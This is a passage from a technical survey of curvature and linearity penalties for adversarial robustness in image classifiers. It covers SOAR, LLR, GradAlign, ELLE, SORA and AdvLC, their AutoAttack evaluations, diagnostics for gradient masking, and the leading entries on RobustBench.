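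| Attack | SOAR: $8/255$ | SOAR: $6/255$ | SOAR: $4/255$ | Adversarial: $8/255$ | Adversarial: $6/255$ | Adversarial: $4/255$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 53.40% | 58.34% | 63.87% | 41.57% | 51.84% | 61.95% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 18.25% | 33.22% | 52.64% | 38.99% | 49.65% | 60.11% |
| FAB, targeted | 20.22% | 34.04% | 53.29% | 39.68% | 50.05% | 60.26% |
| Square Attack | 35.94% | 49.65% | 63.90% | 47.84% | 56.09% | 63.02% |

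At $8/255$, switching the attack from cross-entropy to the targeted DLR loss lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than three points and SOAR's by 35. SOAR's robust accuracy is therefore at most 18.25%, under half that of adversarial training. Combining the four attacks could only lower it.

The $\ell_2$ results are worse. At a radius of 1.74, accuracy was 51.37% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.97% with the targeted DLR loss. With adversarial training, accuracy under the DLR attack was 22.00%.

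Ma and colleagues give three possible explanations: SOAR may have overfitted to attacks that use the cross-entropy loss, it may partly mask its gradients, and the second-order approximation may hold only for perturbations smaller than those it was meant to cover.

Overfitting to cross-entropy attacks is hard to separate from masking. The cross-entropy gradient is masked, whatever the cause, if it doesn't lead to adversarial examples that other attacks can find. The Square Attack results show that some masking occurs. At $8/255$, this gradient-free attack beats the cross-entropy attack by more than 17 points, while on the adversarially trained network it loses by six. SimBA, which is also gradient-free, had revealed no masking, but it was also much weaker than Square Attack in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on MNIST.

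How the masking works is less clear. The SOAR network is still heavily saturated, since its average confidence stays near 98% on images perturbed by one step, while the adversarially trained network's drops from 70% to 65%. But gradients rounding to zero can't be the whole explanation, because nearly all of the SOAR network's gradient entries are nonzero and an $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only their signs.

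The two versions of APGD differ in both their loss and their use of target classes. Square Attack has no target classes in this test, so targeting can't be the whole explanation. Running the cross-entropy attack against each wrong class in turn, with the logits divided by a constant, would show how much each factor contributes.

Ma and colleagues argue that gradient masking can't account for all of SOAR's robustness. They point out that defences relying entirely on masking fall to 0% accuracy under attacks that don't use gradients, while SOAR keeps 68.57% under SimBA and 35.94% under Square Attack. These figures are weak evidence, because the targeted DLR attack found many adversarial examples that both attacks missed. A better argument is that SOAR keeps 18.25% accuracy under the DLR attack, while an ordinary ResNet-10 keeps only 0.14% under 20 steps of plain PGD. The same argument fails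 for $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 1.74, because SOAR's accuracy there is below 1%.

The results at smaller radii fit the third explanation. Under the targeted DLR attack, SOAR trails adversarial training by 20.7 points at $8/255$, 16.4 at $6/255$ and 7.5 at $4/255$. FOAR differs from SOAR mainly in lacking the second-order term. At $8/255$, FOAR's accuracy under the DLR attack was 27.56%, nine points higher than SOAR's, although it was 24 points lower under PGD. At $4/255$, SOAR leads under the DLR attack, with 52.64% to FOAR's 46.91%. But FOAR's clean accuracy is 22 points lower, so SOAR's lead at $4/255$ may come as much from accuracy on clean images as from resistance to attack.

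## Penalties on departure from a linear loss across the ball

CURE and SOAR estimate curvature from the change in gradient over a single step, so neither directly constrains the loss beyond that step or in other directions. The local linearity regularizer (LLR) of Qin and colleagues instead searches the perturbation ball for the point where the loss differs most from its linear approximation, and penalizes that difference.

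### A bound on the adversarial loss

For a perturbation $\delta$, the linearization error is

$$g(\delta) = \big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|,$$

and $\gamma(\epsilon,x)$ is its largest value over the ball. Unlike Finlay and Oberman's $\omega(\epsilon)$, it belongs to a single image and counts errors in both directions. For every $\delta$ in the ball,

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon,x).$$

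To prove this, we add and subtract the predicted change, which gives $\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x) = \delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x) + \big[\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big]$. By the triangle inequality, $|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|$ is at most $|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|$ plus the absolute value of the bracket, which is $g(\delta) \le \gamma(\epsilon,x)$.

In the logistic example, raising $k$ from 10 to 100 made the gradient 600 times smaller, which lowered the gradient penalty. But it raised $\gamma$ from 0.46 to 10.0, because the search for $\gamma$ covers the far side of the boundary, where the loss is high.

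LLR penalizes both terms of the bound. If $\delta^*$ is the perturbation with the largest linearization error, the training objective is

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x) + \mu\,|\delta^*\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|.$$

LLR's last term penalizes the predicted change only at $\delta^*$, and this change can be small even if the gradient is large. In the paper's public NeurIPS 2019 reviews, one reviewer pointed out that the bound has to hold for every $\delta$, which suggests penalizing the gradient's norm instead.

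Qin and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that $\gamma$ alone also limits the slope. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, so if the logits change a lot across the ball, the loss can't stay linear. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct class and $e$ the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. Then

$$|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p}\,\big(\gamma(\epsilon,x)+|e|\big)}.$$

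The square root makes this a weak limit. With $p = 0.8$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and no approximation error, the predicted change in loss can be as large as 0.5. That may be why dropping the extra term lowered robust accuracy from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.00% to 41.30% on ImageNet.

### The training step

For each batch of images, LLR does the following:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation in the ball for each image.
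2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps that increase $g(\delta)$, projecting back into the ball after each one.
3. Compute the objective, using the final perturbation as $\delta^*$.
4. Update the weights to reduce it.

The search needs a random start because the gradient of $g$, apart from its sign, is $\nabla\ell(x+\delta)-\nabla\ell(x)$. This is zero at $\delta = 0$, so a search that began at the image would never move. CURE penalizes this same difference at one fixed point, while LLR uses it to search for the point where the error is greatest.

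Steps 1 and 2 are almost the same as the inner loop of adversarial training, and each step of the search needs a new backward pass, as in PGD. LLR also has to differentiate an input gradient with respect to the weights, which requires double backpropagation, so it can save time only if it needs fewer steps than adversarial training. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked why anyone should minimize an upper bound on the rise in loss when PGD training minimizes the rise itself.

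When the search is weak, a network in adversarial training can reach a low training loss by curving the loss surface so that a short attack lands on a harmless point. LLR counts this as a large error because the true loss at that point is far below the linear prediction. The LLR penalty can still be too low if the search misses the places where the error is large, but making the gradient at the image misleading does not reduce it.

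### Training with one or two inner steps

Qin and colleagues tested this by training CIFAR-10 networks with very short searches. They set $\mu = 0$ to isolate the linearity term and used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Both attacks in the table maximize a difference between logits, with 200 steps from each of 20 random starts.

| Training at $8/255$ | Inner steps | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
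| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Linearity term only | 1 | 93.03% | 1.80% | 1.60% |
| Linearity term only | 2 | 90.46% | 46.47% | 44.50% |

When LLR and adversarial training both use two steps, they differ only in what the search maximizes, and this difference determines whether the network gains any robustness. Two-step LLR gave values of $\gamma$ on test images similar to those from 20-step adversarial training. One step was not enough for either method.

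In a separate experiment on a slightly wider network, adversarial training also scored 0% with one or two steps, but reached 45.91% with four and 46.14% with sixteen. The linearization error on the training images was around 10 in the networks that scored 0% and around 0.1 in the others.

But two-step adversarial training doesn't always fail. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a smaller network with two steps of length $\epsilon/2$, and it kept 48.43% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. They think most of the difference comes from their learning-rate schedule, which can act like early stopping, and from using the gradient's signs instead of the Adam optimizer. Their attack is somewhat weaker than the multi-targeted one, and their network's clean accuracy was 82.15%, about eight points below that of two-step LLR.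 So LLR seems to work with a short search in conditions where adversarial training collapses, but a well-tuned two-step baseline can be much more robust than the one that scored 0% in the table.

### Stronger attacks and ImageNet

For their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Qin and colleagues used ten inner steps, so LLR had little or no speed advantage there. They tested the LLR-trained network with attacks of increasing strength, from a short untargeted attack to the full multi-targeted one, and its accuracy fell 2.18 points, from 53.32% to 51.14%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture and activations fell 5.64 points, from 54.43% to 48.79%. The weaker attack alone would therefore have wrongly ranked adversarial training above LLR.

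These results suggest that ordinary adversarial training may mask gradients slightly. Part of the larger drop may instead come from the change of target classes, since an untargeted attack can move toward the wrong class even when the gradients are informative. All of these attacks used gradients.

Qin and colleagues showed the saving in computation on ImageNet, where they trained a 152-layer residual network. The denoising network in the table is adversarially trained and has extra layers that filter noise from its internal features. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the untargeted attack on the first 1,000 test images.

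| Training | $\epsilon$ | Inner steps | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | $4/255$ | 30 | 69.20% | 39.70% |
| Denoising | $4/255$ | 30 | 69.70% | 38.90% |
| LLR | $4/255$ | 2 | 72.70% | 47.00% |
| Adversarial | $16/255$ | 30 | 64.10% | 6.30% |
| Denoising | $16/255$ | 30 | 66.80% | 7.50% |
| LLR | $16/255$ | 10 | 51.20% | 6.10% |

At $4/255$, LLR is better than adversarial training on both measures, and it trained in 7 hours compared with 36 on the same hardware. The lead of 7.3 points is too large to be sampling error. But there is no ImageNet figure for the multi-targeted attack, which was the strongest on CIFAR-10, because running it on 1,000 classes would have taken days on 50 graphics processors.

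At $16/255$ the advantage disappears. LLR needs five times as many inner steps, and it is no more robust than adversarial training, with clean accuracy 12.9 points lower. Qin and colleagues question whether this $\epsilon$ is a sensible test. In one of their examples, the attack erased the kerb beside a bobsled and added faint shapes to the white background. Even so, keeping the loss close to linear is evidently harder over a ball four times as wide.

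### Flatness instead of linearity

A linear loss can still be steep, and a steep loss is easy to attack. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, therefore argue that robustness requires flatness and not linearity. Their penalty is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball:

$$G(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\nabla\ell(x+\delta)\|_1.$$

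This gives a bound with no linearization error in it. The change in loss between two points is the integral of the slope along the line between them, so

$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x)+\int_0^1 \delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x+t\delta)\,dt \;\le\; \ell(x)+\epsilon\,G(x).$$

When the search radius is zero, the penalty reduces to the ordinary gradient-norm penalty.

Xu and colleagues also plotted the loss of their trained network around two images and described it as flat rather than linear. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because a loss that is flat everywhere in the ball is also close to linear there. If the gradient norm is at most $G$ throughout the ball, then the actual and the predicted change in loss are each at most $\epsilon G$, so the linearization error is at most $2\epsilon G$. A penalty on linearity alone could still leave the loss steep, but LLR has a second term that penalizes the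 slope.

Finding the steepest point is difficult in practice because the search has to follow the derivative of the gradient's size. If the loss is exactly flat and then rises suddenly at a ReLU kink, that derivative is zero on the flat part, so the search fails for the same reason a gradient attack does.

Xu and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST, with a small convolutional network and $\epsilon = 0.3$. Under 40-step PGD, the method kept 96.82% accuracy, compared with 95.63% for LLR and 95.37% for adversarial training. The other attacks were FGSM, a version of FGSM with momentum, and an attack that adjusts the direction and size of the perturbation separately. All four attacks use gradients, and none ran for more than 40 steps. A lead of about one point under these attacks is weak evidence, because the weaknesses of clean logit pairing and logit squeezing on the same dataset at the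 same $\epsilon$ became clear only under PGD with 10,000 restarts. Xu and colleagues also used LLR's original CIFAR-10 penalty weights, which may not suit MNIST.

### Gradient alignment and catastrophic overfitting

Other researchers have used linearity penalties for a narrower purpose, which is to keep adversarial training with FGSM from collapsing. FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly when the gradient is constant over the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how far this holds by the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

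$$\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big), \qquad \eta \text{ uniform in the ball}.$$

They trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at $8/255$ and recorded this gradient alignment on test images. Around epoch 23, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

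Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same behavior in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. During the collapse, one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify such filters in deep networks.

Their penalty, GradAlign, is one minus the cosine above, added to the FGSM training loss. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, so GradAlign makes the loss more linear without making it flatter. It barely improved robustness when used without FGSM examples. As the LLR bound suggests, reducing the linearization error isn't enough if the predicted change in loss stays large, and training on FGSM examples reduces that change.

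The next table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five training runs. The models in the gradient-norm and CURE rows were trained with both the penalty and FGSM.

| Training | $\epsilon = 8/255$ | $\epsilon = 16/255$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM + gradient-norm penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM + CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
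| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At $8/255$ all three penalties prevent the collapse and give similar results. At $16/255$ the gradient-norm penalty becomes unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points between runs, while the two penalties that compare gradients at separate points are much more reliable. This is fairly direct evidence that a penalty at the data point alone controls the loss over too little of a large ball.

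The random start that Wong and colleagues recommended only raises the perturbation size at which FGSM training fails. It extended the range in which training works from $6/255$ to $9/255$, but at $10/255$ accuracy under PGD was zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start mainly shortens the average perturbation. When they stopped training early, FGSM with no randomness and a step of $7/255$ did about as well, at 45.35% compared with 45.60% with the random start.

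Under AutoAttack, the GradAlign network's accuracy was 44.54% at $8/255$ and 20.56% at $16/255$. Its drop of more than eight points at the larger radius is similar to that of ten-step PGD training, which fell from 33.24% to 24.77% under AutoAttack in a later study, so the drop alone is little reason for suspicion.

GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because it requires double backpropagation. On SVHN at $12/255$, it kept 24.04% accuracy, compared with 38.32% for ten-step PGD training and 18.50% for a classifier that always predicts the same class. On CIFAR-10 at $32/255$, it avoided the collapse, but clean accuracy was only 23.07%. On ImageNet, it gave no benefit at radii up to $6/255$ because plain FGSM training didn't collapse there.

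### ELLE

The slowdown led Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, to a penalty that uses no input gradients. ELLE penalizes the local linearity error that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later measured in their Swin networks, using two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the ball and a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

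$$\big|\ell\big((1-\alpha)x_a+\alpha x_b\big)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a)-\alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big|^2.$$

For a smooth loss, the difference inside the bars is approximately $\tfrac12\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times the second derivative along $x_a - x_b$. ELLE therefore also penalizes curvature, but measures it over distances comparable to the size of the ball. It needs three extra evaluations of the loss and no double backpropagation.

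Like GradAlign, ELLE is added to FGSM training, which provides the adversarial examples. A variant, ELLE-A, starts with a penalty weight of zero. Whenever the linearization error exceeds its past average by more than two standard deviations, the weight jumps to its maximum and then decays. Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced this variant because constant regularization seemed unnecessary early in training, when it already made the error ten times lower than in plain FGSM training, well before any collapse.

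They compared these methods with one another and with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean, $8/255$ | AutoAttack, $8/255$ | Clean, $16/255$ | AutoAttack, $16/255$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLR | 75.02% | 42.18% | 42.81% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 77.74% | 43.60% | 52.49% | 18.25% |
| GradAlign | 80.50% | 44.66% | 44.35% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 80.13% | 42.78% | 59.73% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 79.81% | 44.32% | 59.21% | 18.03% |
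| Ten-step PGD | 79.11% | 46.95% | 59.64% | 24.77% |

ELLE and ELLE-A took less than half as long to train as the other three penalties. Their robust accuracy is about the same as the others', so the main gains are in speed and, at $16/255$, in clean accuracy. GradAlign's clean accuracy at that radius had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. LLR does much better at $8/255$ than the 1.60% that Qin and colleagues found with one inner step, but that experiment left out the gradient term.

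The best penalty trails PGD training by 2.3 points at $8/255$ and by 6.5 points at $16/255$. Preventing a collapse makes FGSM training usable, but its single step still works much worse than PGD's ten when the ball is large.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also warn that an easy test can hide delayed catastrophic overfitting, in which a method works at one radius or training length but collapses at a larger radius or with longer training. One example is N-FGSM, which adds strong random noise to the image before the FGSM step. At a radius of $12/255$, adding the ELLE penalty to N-FGSM raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.18% to 26.35%.

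*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, a 2021 study of a simple network, concluded that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent a collapse but is not necessary. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines a penalty on the linearization error with a change to the size of the attack step.

### Changing the attack step

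In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) use no penalty and change only the attack step. They took a network that had collapsed during FGSM training at $8/255$ and attacked it with FGSM steps of other lengths. Accuracy was low at $2/255$ but high at $6/255$. The loss had become low around the point where the training attack landed but stayed high on the way there. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to perturbations of a fixed size.

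This seems to conflict with an experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who trained a network with ten-step PGD but moved every perturbation to a corner of the ball. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, and they concluded that variety among the perturbations was not crucial. The two results can both be right, because an iterative search recomputes the gradient on its way to the corner and so is less likely to go wrong where the loss rises and then falls. A one-step attack computes the gradient only once, so it may need the variety.

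SORA estimates how linear the loss is by comparing the gradient at the start of the attack step with the gradient at its end. The weight update already includes nearly all the computation needed for the second gradient, so the comparison adds almost no computation. When the two gradients differ, SORA shortens the next attack step, and it also draws a random step length for each pixel value. In one FGSM run, the cosine between the two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time, and ELLE's responded later.

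Teymourian and colleagues trained with each method on several datasets without changing its settings. On PathMNIST, a medical-image dataset, SORA had 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. ELLE was also robust but took considerably more time or memory. For some older methods, no settings worked on PathMNIST, or the ones that did greatly reduced performance on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. A penalty weight that prevents collapse on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on other datasets.

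### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training also has a slower problem called robust overfitting. Accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on test images, usually after the first cut in the learning rate. Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, traced this problem partly to the input gradients.

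They first showed that minimizing the loss on clean images contributes to the problem. Adversarial training implicitly minimizes this loss, because the loss on an attacked image is the clean loss plus the increase the attack causes. When they subtracted a fraction of the clean loss from the training objective, the gap between training and test images shrank. Adding a squared gradient penalty to ordinary training also shrank it.

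Curvature makes the problem worse by weakening the training attack. Li and Spratling divided the rise in loss from the training attack by the rise from 50-step PGD. This ratio fell during training as the loss became more curved, and it was more sensitive to curvature when the training attack was FGSM than when it was ten-step PGD. Weaker training attacks constrain the gradients less, so the gradients can grow again.

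If so, explicit penalties should help. Li and Spratling tested several on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ and proposed their own, AdvLC, which penalizes the largest tenth of the differences between the logits for a clean image and those for its adversarial example. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best point in training and at the end.

| Added penalty | One-step: best | One-step: end | Ten-step: best | Ten-step: end |
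| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.77% | 34.19% | 46.50% | 40.42% |
| Squared gradient norm | 43.96% | 35.98% | 46.45% | 41.90% |
| CURE | 44.18% | 39.33% | 46.24% | 42.38% |
| GradAlign | 41.03% | 33.95% | 45.01% | 38.96% |
| AdvLC | 47.07% | 42.71% | 48.73% | 45.11% |

The gradient-norm penalty and CURE raise the peak of one-step training by about two points. With ten-step training, they reduce the later decline but don't raise the peak. GradAlign helps in neither case, according to Li and Spratling because it doesn't account for the size of the gradient. AdvLC is the only penalty in the table that raises the peak of ten-step training, which it does by acting on the logits at the attacked image instead of the gradient at the clean image. It therefore needs no double backpropagation and made one-step training only about 15% slower.

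## Which penalties keep their accuracy under the same attacks

Papers that propose a penalty usually use their own networks, training schedules and attacks, so readers cannot rank the penalties by comparing results across papers. Better evidence comes from teams that ran the same attacks on several kinds of network.

### CURE, LLR and adversarial training

Qin and colleagues compared LLR with CURE, TRADES and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$. They took some networks from other researchers and trained the rest themselves, with softplus activations and a shared schedule. Their attacks, from weakest to strongest, were 20 steps of PGD, an untargeted attack on the logits, and the multi-targeted attack.

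| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Untargeted | Multi-targeted | Weakest to strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial, published | 87.25% | 48.89% | 45.92% | 44.54% | −4.35 |
| CURE, published | 80.76% | 39.76% | 38.87% | 37.57% | −2.19 |
| Adversarial, retrained | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% | −7.97 |
| CURE, retrained | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% | −3.13 |
| TRADES, retrained | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% | −2.15 |
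| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% | −3.11 |

Among the networks Qin and colleagues trained, adversarial training gives the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD but ranks third under the multi-targeted attack, behind LLR and TRADES. CURE has the lowest accuracy under both attacks, though the gap between it and adversarial training shrinks from 8.2 points to 3.4. CURE and LLR lost less accuracy than adversarial training under the stronger attacks, whereas they should have lost more if they masked gradients more.

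Retraining raised CURE's accuracy under the strongest attack from 37.57% to 45.43%, a gain larger than the gap between any two of the retrained networks. Qin and colleagues attribute such gains largely to their learning-rate schedule. The activation function probably helped too. On a larger network, switching from ReLU to softplus raised the accuracy of adversarial training from 46.89% to 49.79%, though it made almost no difference to TRADES. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce even CURE's published results. CURE's measured accuracy therefore depends on the training recipe as much as on the penalty.

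All of these attacks use gradients, but Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, on two original CURE networks and the larger of the two LLR networks. The numbers after "WideResNet" give a network's depth and width.

| Network | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | All of AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
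| LLR, WideResNet-40-8 | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 41.4% | 41.72% | 38.50% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 36.65% | 33.70% | 43.46% | 33.70% |
| Adversarial, WideResNet-34-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of 48 of 49 networks. The exception was the LLR network, which Qin and colleagues had already attacked from 180 starting points per image, with 200 steps from each. The CURE networks lost 2.9 and 2.6 points, about as much as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

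Of the 10,000 test images, every one that withstood the targeted DLR attack on either CURE network also withstood the other three attacks. On the LLR network, the other three broke one image that the targeted DLR attack had not. Square Attack was the weakest attack in the table on every network, whereas on SOAR it had beaten the cross-entropy attack by 17 points. So for CURE and LLR, a gradient-based attack with a suitable loss breaks essentially every image that AutoAttack can break.

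Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues turned this comparison into a warning flag in *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper that introduced the leaderboard. AutoAttack now raises the flag if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieve. They added it because of the defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. That network had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times. The leaderboard lists the flag as unknown for CURE and LLR, but by Croce and Hein's figures neither comes near the threshold.

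### Jacobian penalties: little masking, little robustness

Gomes tested Jacobian penalties at three strengths on CIFAR-10, along with CURE and networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples. All the attacks in the table use $\epsilon = 8/255$. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack on images from the training set.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | SPSA | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, training images |
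| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, weight 0.1 | 77.5% | 12.0% | 4.5% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Jacobian penalty, weight 0.5 | 71.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, weight 1 | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| CURE | 77.5% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 48.0% | 33.5% | 39.0% |
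| FGSM at $16/255$ | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD at $8/255$ | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 61.0% |

The attacks on the Jacobian-penalized networks rank in the order expected when gradients are informative. AutoAttack is slightly stronger than PGD, PGD is stronger than FGSM, and the gradient-free SPSA is the weakest. But these networks have little robustness. The strongest penalty reduced clean accuracy to 63.5% and still left only 10% accuracy under AutoAttack.

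The last column shows that such penalties do not protect even the training images, where they act directly, so the problem is not only a failure to generalize to new images. AutoAttack reduced accuracy on the training images to between 4.5% and 12.5%. Small derivatives at an image were not enough to remove the adversarial examples within $8/255$ of it.

Training on FGSM examples at $16/255$ produced the opposite pattern. When Gomes attacked that network at the same radius, its accuracy was 88.5% under FGSM, compared with 71.0% on clean images, and zero under PGD. At $8/255$, its accuracy was 77.0% under FGSM and zero under AutoAttack.

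The PGD-trained network that CURE outperforms in this table is a poor baseline because it shows clear robust overfitting. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.0% on training images but 27.5% on test images.

Gomes's study is a single-author preprint with drafting notes left in the text. One of them, "I am not super sure about this next part", introduces the argument that a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks indicates masking. Nearly all the scores are multiples of half a point, so the test set probably had about 200 images. CURE's drop from 35.5% to 33.5% would then be a difference of four images, and the standard error of either figure is about three points. The SPSA scores are whole numbers, so that sample was probably even smaller. But five other published networks appear in both this study and Croce and Hein's, and their accuracies under AutoAttack agree to within 2.6 points.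 The large differences in Gomes's results are therefore credible, but differences of a few points are too small to rely on.

### Measuring masking without a strong attack

Gomes's main aim was to find cheap measurements that reveal how far a network masks its gradients. The study proposes five, each averaged over images:

- The gradient norm is the $\ell_2$ length of the input gradient. Gomes expected masked networks to have a large one, because their loss rises sharply near the image and then falls.
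- The FGSM-PGD cosine compares the direction of the FGSM perturbation with that of a ten-step PGD perturbation.
- PGD collinearity is the cosine between the perturbations after successive PGD steps, which is low if the attack keeps changing course.
- The linearization error is the relative error in predicting the chosen class's logit at a perturbed image from its value and gradient at the original.
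- "Robustness information" compares the gradient of a difference between logits at the image with the same gradient at the boundary point that DeepFool finds.

Gomes checked how well each measurement tracked the gap between a network's accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks. The FGSM-PGD cosine and PGD collinearity did best. Robustness information did worst, possibly because it depends on how well DeepFool works on each network. The FGSM-PGD cosine tracks the gap partly by construction, since a network's accuracy under FGSM and PGD will usually differ when the two attacks move in different directions.

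The next table adds adversarial interpolation, a published defence that kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD.

| Training | Gradient norm | FGSM-PGD cosine | PGD collinearity | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.0% |
| FGSM at $16/255$ | 0.742 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.022 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 39.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, weight 1 | 0.025 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 10.0% |
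| PGD at $8/255$ | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 27.5% |
| CURE | 0.012 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 33.5% |

Both cosines are low for the FGSM-trained network, but they are equally low for the ordinary network, even though PGD breaks it easily. A low score evidently indicates that one gradient step is a poor guide to the worst perturbation, whether or not the network has a defense. Gomes also warns that the values depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs its own robust network as a reference.

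A good score doesn't imply robustness either. The strongest Jacobian penalty and PGD training gave similar clean accuracy, gradient norms and cosines, yet the PGD-trained network was nearly three times as accurate under AutoAttack. Adversarial interpolation also produced gradients about as small as those from PGD training, but testing with PGD overstated that network's accuracy by 34.5 points.

For gradient penalties, the cosines have a more specific blind spot. Teymourian and colleagues analysed a similar measurement, the cosine between the input gradients before and after an attack step. For a short step of length $\alpha$ in direction $v$, they showed that

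$$1-\cos \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_\perp\|^2, \qquad h = \frac{Hv}{\|g\|},$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $h_\perp$ is the part of $h$ at right angles to $g$. Curvature that changes only the gradient's length therefore has no effect on the cosine. In the earlier logistic example, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so the cosine is 1 even at $k = 100$, when the loss is almost flat at the data point and very steep farther out. The gradient norm is no help there, because it is tiny and Gomes's criterion associates masking with large values.

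Low scores are also inconclusive. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* reports that robustness sometimes kept rising after local linearity had fallen considerably. These measurements can help an evaluator decide which networks need stronger attacks, but they cannot replace the attacks.

### The leaders in 2026

RobustBench listed 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ in April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that they all date from 2018 to 2024, so the leading entries are about two years old.

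The top entry on the leaderboard is an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 that used 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The second entry is the same network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which reduces small variations in the network's internal features. Its accuracy was 75.28% under standard AutoAttack but fell to 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse. The leaderboard ranks networks by their lowest known accuracy, whereas Bunzel uses the standard AutoAttack figure and calls the MeanSparse version the most robust.

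The next three entries also use adversarial training, with 50 to 300 million synthetic images. Croce and colleagues found in 2021 that the best entries were variants of PGD training with additions such as extra data, early stopping and averaged weights, and adversarial training still leads. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a study where robustness grows with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

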